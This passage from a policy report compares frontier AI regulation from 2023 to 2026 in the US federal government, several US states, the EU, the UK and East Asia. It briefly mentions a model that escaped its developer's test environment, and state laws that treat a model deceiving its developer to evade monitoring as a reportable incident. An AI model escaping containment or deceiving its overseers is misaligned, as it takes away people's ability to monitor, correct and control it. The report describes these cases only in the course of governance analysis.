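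The statement of 5 December is the strongest of this evidence, because the companies signed it and the White House circulated it. It shows that developers report dangerous findings to the government and consult it about disclosure. The request to pause is more doubtful because of the agency's denial. The claim about rejected models matters most for judging the regime but has the least evidence. Only the June directive and the limits on GPT-5.6 are public, and VandeHei names no other models.

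### The executive record under the five questions

| Step | Leading goal | Tool | Setting | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Safe development, alongside innovation | Reports to government; optional testing | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Reporting bound developers; repealed January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Speed | Deregulation; optional testing | None | White House; CAISI for tests | None |
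| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Speed | Lawsuits and funding threats | State laws that officials find burdensome | Justice and Commerce Departments | Binds agencies only |
| Framework for Congress, March 2026 | Speed | Proposed preemption | None | Congress | None |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | National security | Optional testing | Companies that sign | CAISI | Voluntary |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Innovation and security | Optional review before release | Up to 30 days; classified cyber threshold | Director of the National Security Agency | Binds agencies; optional for developers |
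| Export directive, 12 June 2026 | National security | Export ban | Two models, all foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Bound one company; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | National security | Staged release | Vetted partners only | Government and OpenAI | Request |
| Framework under Order 14409, August 2026 | Innovation and security | Optional review | Unpublished | As in Order 14409 | Voluntary |
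| Reported cryptography request, late 2026 | National security | Pause in research | Code-breaking work | National Security Agency | Request, which the agency disputes |

Only Biden's reporting duty and the June directive bound a developer. Trump repealed the duty, and his own Commerce Department withdrew the directive.

On the first question, officials have partly redefined the problem. In 2025 they saw regulation as the problem. By the summer of 2026 the government was building tests of what models could do, and the director of the CIA was comparing the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. Officials' measurements therefore matched their statements, at least for cyber capabilities.

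It is harder to tell how the government ranked its goals. Security took priority over speed in June, when the government kept a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market for 18 days, and again when OpenAI delayed its launch. Speed got more weight in May, when Trump dropped the 90-day draft, and at the end of June, when promises were enough to get Fable 5 back on sale. A government that had settled on a new ranking would probably have acted more consistently, and would have had less reason to keep its framework private.

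### Congress

Only Congress can give the government a lasting general power over frontier models, and it has received several proposals for doing so. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the strictest, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Later proposals drew more attention in 2026.

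| Proposal | Developers covered | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Revenue above $500 million | Licensed private auditors | Court injunctions | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Three tiers, starting at 10²⁶ operations | Yearly audit; constant assessment of the biggest | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary | Overrides new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
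| Senate talks, September | The most capable models | In dispute | Government may block a release; company may go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, House outline, November | Frontier developers | Outside reviewers | Emergency authority | States may go further |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first two. Under the June draft, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it put lives at immediate risk, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* also describes licensed "independent verification organizations", private auditors that would check whether a developer followed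 its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. CAISI would get a basis in statute and $100 million a year for three years.

Critics focused on the preemption of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. That worry is reasonable, because states could not make up for any weak federal enforcement of the new duties until the preemption clause expired.

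Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The June directive had ended by then, and a model had escaped from its developer's test environment that same week. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the earlier one. It would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but would leave them free to regulate how people use AI. It may also last longer, because the sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit.

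They also divided developers into tiers by size. Any company using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a framework and a yearly audit. A licensed auditor would continuously assess companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion, and could see their unredacted records at any time.

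The biggest addition was a power to stop a model. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An auditor who finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Catastrophic here means a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, crimes that the model commits without meaningful oversight, or escape from human control.
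2. The secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model, including its use inside the company. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer may ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and may then go to a federal court in Washington.

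Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. By contrast, the letter of 12 June gave no details and set no end date. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would give the government a new power but also reduce its freedom to improvise. An official who wanted to avoid the procedure could still describe the danger as something else, such as an ordinary export risk.

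Under the bill, developers would still not need permission to release a model, and the government would have to prove its case to stop one. This is closer to the 1906 drug law than to the 1938 one, except that developers would have to look for dangers and pay someone to check their work. Auditors would accept mitigation if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a useful enough model could pass with considerable risk remaining. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's press release for the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), both lead sponsors promise to protect the public and innovation. If it passed, the bill would clearly change the tools of federal policy. Whether it would change the ranking of goals would depend on how auditors and commerce secretaries weighed benefits against risk.

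Senate leaders were negotiating a similar bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would put a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published no text. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) identifies OpenAI as the most supportive company.

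House members were getting impatient. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal to the House leadership on 16 September. A day later Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

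In November, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were revising their bill, two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of a rival, the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Nearly all of this is also in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act would be, in Jacobs' words, "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants her state, Utah, to keep the right to set its own safeguards, so the argument over preemption doesn't follow party lines.

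By the autumn of 2026, members of both parties who were writing frontier AI bills largely agreed on what developers should have to do, and even on giving the government some power to stop a model. They disagreed about state laws and about who should test models. The companies did not resist regulation as the drug and food industries had in the 1930s, at least in public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all, on the same day, asked for strict limits.

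Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. LegiScan's tracking page for H.R. 9925, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after 23 July, when the House received the bill and sent it to two committees. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

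## What US states and other governments did

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI while Congress argued about what to require of developers. All three laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. In early December 2026, only California's was in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in two stages, at the start of 2027 and the start of 2028.

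### California's two attempts

California's first bill went much further than the law it eventually passed. S.B. 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models on which someone else had spent $10 million or more. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled, and the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, according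 to a bill summary on LegiPlex. Companies that rented out computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. In the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, which reproduces the veto message, thezvi objects that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

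Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't explain why he signed S.B. 53, also Wiener's, exactly a year later. Its $500 million revenue threshold makes it narrower than the bill he had rejected. An early draft would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, which would have at least partly addressed his objection, but CSIS found that legislators dropped that provision. He probably signed S.B. 53 because it requires much less. It omits the earlier bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model, its off-switch and audit requirements, and its duties on computing providers.

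S.B. 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Besides the framework, a developer must publish a report with each new model. According to the National Law Review, it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are at imminent risk. Companies may not punish employees who report dangers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, under the penalty clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

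That last clause matters most because it lets the state enforce a promise that companies used to make voluntarily. But each company still writes its own framework. If the framework is vague, there is little to violate, and no California official can reject it for being too weak.

The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as both boosting innovation and protecting the public, and gives federal inaction as a reason for the state to act. When those two goals conflicted in September 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

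### New York and Illinois

New York repeated the sequence in about six months. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and much of the new text comes from California's law.

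New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on release. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Protection for whistleblowers and a duty to use outside evaluators, which were in earlier versions, were also removed, according to CSIS.

New York kept some provisions that California lacks. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to administer the law. The department can write further rules without going back to the legislature. The addition is small, but gradualists watch for this kind of change because an office with staff, a budget and rule-making power can tighten a law that began as mostly paperwork.

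Illinois went further than either of the other states when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states had required. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explaining any departures. Under the Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

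An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and the framework. Unlike auditors under the federal bills, the Illinois auditor does not have to decide whether the framework itself is good enough. The public and the state get a redacted copy of the report.

| Bill or law | Who it covers | Time to report an incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
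| California S.B. 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost at least $100 million | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the cost of computing for the model, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California S.B. 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers earning over $500 million | 15 days | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | $1 million | January 2026 |
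| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as S.B. 53 | 72 hours | Optional, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Same as S.B. 53 | 72 hours | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

(In all three enacted laws the deadline shortens to 24 hours when somebody is in immediate danger.)

The fines are small. They apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The definition of an incident is broad, however. In New York and Illinois, it includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Both states' laws also call for a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

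From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people. Although this requirement resembles a licence, neither law lets an official reject a statement because the model is dangerous.

By the five questions, these states have redefined the problem, since their laws are about what a model could do. They have also changed their tools, from voluntary commitments to binding ones. It is less certain whether they have changed how they rank their goals. New York's legislature found that the major developers already wrote and published such frameworks, so the law mainly brings everyone else up to the industry's standard. A rule that requires companies to do what they already do rarely forces a choice between speed and safety.

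### Colorado

Colorado is the clearest case of a state backing out, though its law addresses a different danger. In May 2024 it passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute, to stop automated systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care and to assess their systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it while calling for changes.

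Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. The attorney general joined the company in asking a federal court to delay enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later senators introduced a replacement, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

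Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not impose a duty of care or require impact assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies must tell people when a system materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, correct wrong data, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

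Colorado moved from preventing harm to helping people contest it afterwards, which this report counts as a move towards the innovation-first side. The old law never took effect, so experience could not have discredited it. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. Industry had lobbied hard, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the law had become a prime target for the Trump administration and that Polis had supported the federal moratorium on state AI rules.

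### What federal preemption would remove

If Congress passed something like the House draft of June 2026, states could no longer enforce the three frontier laws, but Colorado's would probably survive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, but would leave them laws that apply generally and laws on how people use AI after release. Some laws, such as chatbot rules, would be hard to classify. They regulate use, but if a company can comply only by training its model differently, a court might see them as regulating development. The later FRONTIER Act would affect the same three laws more directly, because they deal almost entirely with transparency, audits and incident reports.

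The effect of preempting the state laws would depend on what replaced them. The June draft copies much of the states' work and would require stricter audits than Illinois does, conducted every six months by licensed auditors. But it would also extend the 72-hour deadline to 15 days, end the disclosure filings, and stop counting a model's deception of its developer as an incident by itself. Preemption without a federal replacement would be a much bigger loss.

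New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar clause that also requires equivalent audits.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest binding rules on frontier models of any government discussed here. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could begin to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

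The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties. Developers of models trained with about 10²³ operations or more have basic duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy. From 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act leaves these four duties vague. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the detail, and companies may sign it as one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

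Outside evaluation was the most disputed part of the Code. The final text requires it, but a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if no qualified evaluator is available. Companies complained that even this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", as quoted by CSIS.

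The EU also counts more things as harm. American state laws set the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The EU treats a single death or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on severity: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

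The EU differs most from the American states in its enforcement powers. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. Developers still don't need permission to release a model, but officials can take one off the market through a published procedure, a power close to the one the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States.

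The EU has retreated on other parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. Its main effect on AI was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those companies use for hiring and credit. These rules were to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. The Commission also wanted to drop the requirement that companies train their staff in AI, and to extend lighter paperwork to mid-sized firms.

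The omnibus did not change the duties on frontier AI. In one respect, the Commission's proposal strengthened central control, by moving supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models to its own AI Office. The May deal also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Most of this is first-order change in Hall's scheme. The deadlines moved and some paperwork shrank, but the aims in the Act's first article, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation, are the same as in 2024. There is a case that the EU retreated further than this suggests. European leaders had become worried about competitiveness after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI harms, which removed a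 policy tool altogether. The EU also postponed the high-risk rules when companies were not ready for them. If it postpones them again in 2027, calling the change a mere adjustment will be harder to defend.

### The United Kingdom

Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and set up the first government institute for testing frontier models, but it has legislated the least. The institute has tested many models, always with the companies' agreement. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

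In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's agenda but kept the part that concerns frontier AI, and its technical work stayed much the same.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to legislate. Ministers expected to publish a bill by the end of the year but put it off into 2025, partly to avoid getting out of step with the new Trump administration. They later said that AI would wait for a broader bill in another session of Parliament.

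Andy Burnham, now prime minister, addressed the subject in much stronger terms on 30 November 2026, in a call that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

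The answer to the first of the five questions is clearly yes here, and having a prime minister chair the committee has moved the subject closer to the centre of government. But this doesn't change any of the government's regulatory tools. A parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first. That could easily delay a bill again, because the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, whose rules are quite different. An agreed text could also make a domestic bill easier to defend against the charge that Britain was acting alone.

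### China, Japan and South Korea

China regulates AI firmly, but mostly to control what chatbots tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, give development and security equal weight. They require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. American and European developers don't face this kind of check before release. Officials can also order a company to suspend a service. The measures don't cover research or products that the public can't use.

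Chinese policy is softer on the dangers that worry frontier AI lawmakers elsewhere. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. A general AI law was in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan.

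Japan has written the innovation-first approach into a statute. Its 2025 law on promoting AI research and use, fully in force since that September, set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and directs companies to cooperate with government policy. It imposes no fines. The government may investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but otherwise relies on existing law.

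South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, falls between the two approaches. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and start-ups. But it also requires the developer of any system trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not collect fines for at least the first year. The Act therefore places a binding safety duty on frontier developers, which no American federal law does, but the fine is negligible for a large company.

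### How general the pattern is

Governments outside Washington have also tended to adopt the milder version of a rule and drop the stronger one. California and New York both removed bans on releasing dangerous models from their legislation. The EU is the main exception, and it enacted its frontier rules in 2024, before competitiveness became a major concern.

The rules that governments later delayed or cut were mostly broad ones. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of companies that merely use AI and had never agreed to anything like them. Frontier rules have survived better because they apply to a handful of developers that already publish frameworks. This could mean that frontier regulation will last, or equally that its duties are so light that no developer has yet found them worth fighting.

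CSIS traces the frontier rules to a small group of people and companies who worked on several of them at once. Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and then helped write the EU's Code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California report. The 10²⁶ threshold in the American state bills came from Biden's repealed order. The similarity between the laws is so far weaker evidence than it seems that governments are independently reaching the same view of the risk.

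| Government | Direction since 2023 | Legal force in December 2026 | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Towards risk governance, by the weaker of two routes | Binding; no power to stop a model | Governor vetoed the stricter bill in 2024 |
| New York | Towards risk governance | Binding from January 2027 | Ban on dangerous releases and larger fines removed before the law took effect |
| Illinois | Towards risk governance, with compulsory audits | Binding in stages, 2027 and 2028 | None |
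| Colorado | Towards prevention of discrimination, then back | Binding from January 2027, on automated decisions | 2024 law delayed, blocked in court and replaced |
| European Union | Towards risk governance, then slower | Binding; Commission can fine, restrict or withdraw a model | High-risk rules delayed; frontier duties kept |
| United Kingdom | Stronger language, same tools | Voluntary testing | Promised bill repeatedly postponed |
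| China | Tighter control of public services | Binding on content; guidance on frontier dangers | General AI law dropped from the 2025 plan |
| Japan | Innovation-first, now in statute | Duty to cooperate, without penalties | None |
| South Korea | Promotion first, with safety duties added | Binding since January 2026; very small fines | Fines suspended for at least a year |

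## Three readings of the US record

The federal government's approach to frontier AI is harder to classify than California's or the EU's, because Congress has passed no law that sets it out. Close observers draw different conclusions from the same orders, letters and bills. Some see a shift towards risk governance. Others think the administration's goals have not changed since 2025 and that it has only added some security measures. A third group doubts that the administration has a settled approach.

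All three readings now have to account for a deal Trump made on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The pact mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. A new task force has 120 days to advise Trump on what to do next.

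### A real shift is under way

In 2025 the administration's main project in AI policy was to stop the states from regulating. Order 14409 looked so different that Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a "fundamental shift" on the day Trump signed it. According to Bullock, senior members of the administration had discussed going further than the order by making developers get a licence before release, as drug companies do from the FDA.

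Some of the people involved have also changed their positions. Representative Obernolte supported the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, which by Bullock's account would have replaced them with essentially nothing. A year later he was sponsoring mandatory audits and a federal power to suspend a model. Representative Trahan wrote that she decided to work with him because of Mythos's cyber abilities. Neither had left office or lost an election, so they seem to have changed their minds about what was needed. But both of their bills would also override state laws, which Obernolte had long wanted.

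The law firm Ropes & Gray, which advises AI companies, warns that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice. In a client alert headed in part "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow", it says that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard of care, meaning what people expect of any responsible company. A developer that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. Participation already looks wide. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

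*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) supports the same idea with a precedent. In 2013 President Obama told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a cybersecurity framework, which it published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, which needed no new law and hardly any new staff. In 2017 President Trump required agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report on their risks. Agencies that did badly could lose technology funding. Government contractors had to use it too, and other companies began to copy them. Ohio, Utah and several other states then gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they met recognised standards such as this one.

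Liu also describes a failure, Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which began in 2012 as a voluntary code that he promised to turn into law. When his administration published a draft bill in 2015, industry called it excessive and privacy groups said it was full of loopholes. It never found a sponsor. Liu argues that the government could impose the cybersecurity framework on its own agencies and suppliers, but had no similar power over Facebook or Google. She thinks AI is more like cybersecurity because AI companies want federal contracts.

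The precedent is encouraging but not enough to show a move to risk governance. By Liu's own account, the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure more than a decade later. Purchasing rules can determine which models the government buys, but a company could still release a dangerous model to everyone else. The government has also used its buying power against a developer's safeguards, as when Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic.

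People who see a shift also tend to overstate how new the review is. The AI Safety Institute already had agreements in 2024 to examine models before release, yet Liu calls the 2026 review the first federal review framework for frontier models. The new parts in June 2026 were the National Security Agency's role, the classified threshold and the government's say over which partners get early access.

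The September accord is the bigger difficulty. Basu writes that it made industry self-regulation Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. If alarming events were pushing the government towards binding rules, this was the moment to propose some. A defender can fairly reply that the accord added outside auditors and is acquiring deadlines, though a company that misses one will not have broken any law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that on 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals, including the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors.

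### The goal has not changed

The White House denies that it changed course. Its fact sheet for Order 14409, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order alongside the 2025 Action Plan and the order against state laws as parts of one effort to keep America ahead. It gives the administration "one goal", to get the best and safest technology into use quickly to defeat threats. The order's purpose section, as printed in the Federal Register, likewise ends one paragraph with "our global AI dominance".

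The order's treatment of powerful models also supports this view. Order 14409 treats a finding that a model is dangerous largely as a reason to give it to defenders early, whereas a risk-governance regime would treat it as a reason to hold the model back. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

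Pillsbury, another law firm, concludes that the order preserves "an innovation-first, voluntary regulatory model". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* similarly describes the federal posture as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first. The administration still held this position in the autumn. At the launch of the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

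Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, explained the reasoning to Curi. He thinks a fixed set of rules would soon be obsolete and could do unintended harm. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law comparable to those of traditional oversight, presumably because directors who hide a bad audit from investors could face lawsuits. This is a fairly pure form of innovation-first thinking, since it relies on existing law and on consequences after something goes wrong. But securities law protects shareholders, who are not the people a model is most likely to hurt.

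Critics who want stricter rules describe the policy similarly. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the order still lets companies release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He also objected to the lack of guidance on what would happen once testers found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticizes the accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight.

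The White House and its critics both have a reason to play down any change, so their agreement is not strong evidence. The White House promised its supporters light regulation, and Beyer and Wheeler are asking for stricter rules. Hall's history is probably better support. British Labour ministers adopted money targets in the 1970s without giving up their Keynesian goals, and Trump could likewise have added a review without changing his own goals.

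The June export directive, which took a leading American model away from everybody, doesn't fit this reading. Permissionless innovation allows such a step after a compelling case of serious harm, but nobody made that case in public. In the fact sheet ten days earlier, the administration had promised not to pick winners and losers. People who think the goal is unchanged can call the directive a lapse that officials soon corrected, but that is harder to argue given the request to hold back GPT-5.6, which makes two interventions in a month.

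### National security control as a separate regime

Some analysts accept that policy changed but think it moved toward national security rather than risk governance. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* makes this claim in its title. Ropes & Gray stresses that it is unusual for an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, to lead in judging commercial products. Federal agencies normally publish a draft standard and invite comments, but outsiders cannot comment on a classified threshold, and a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will pass it.

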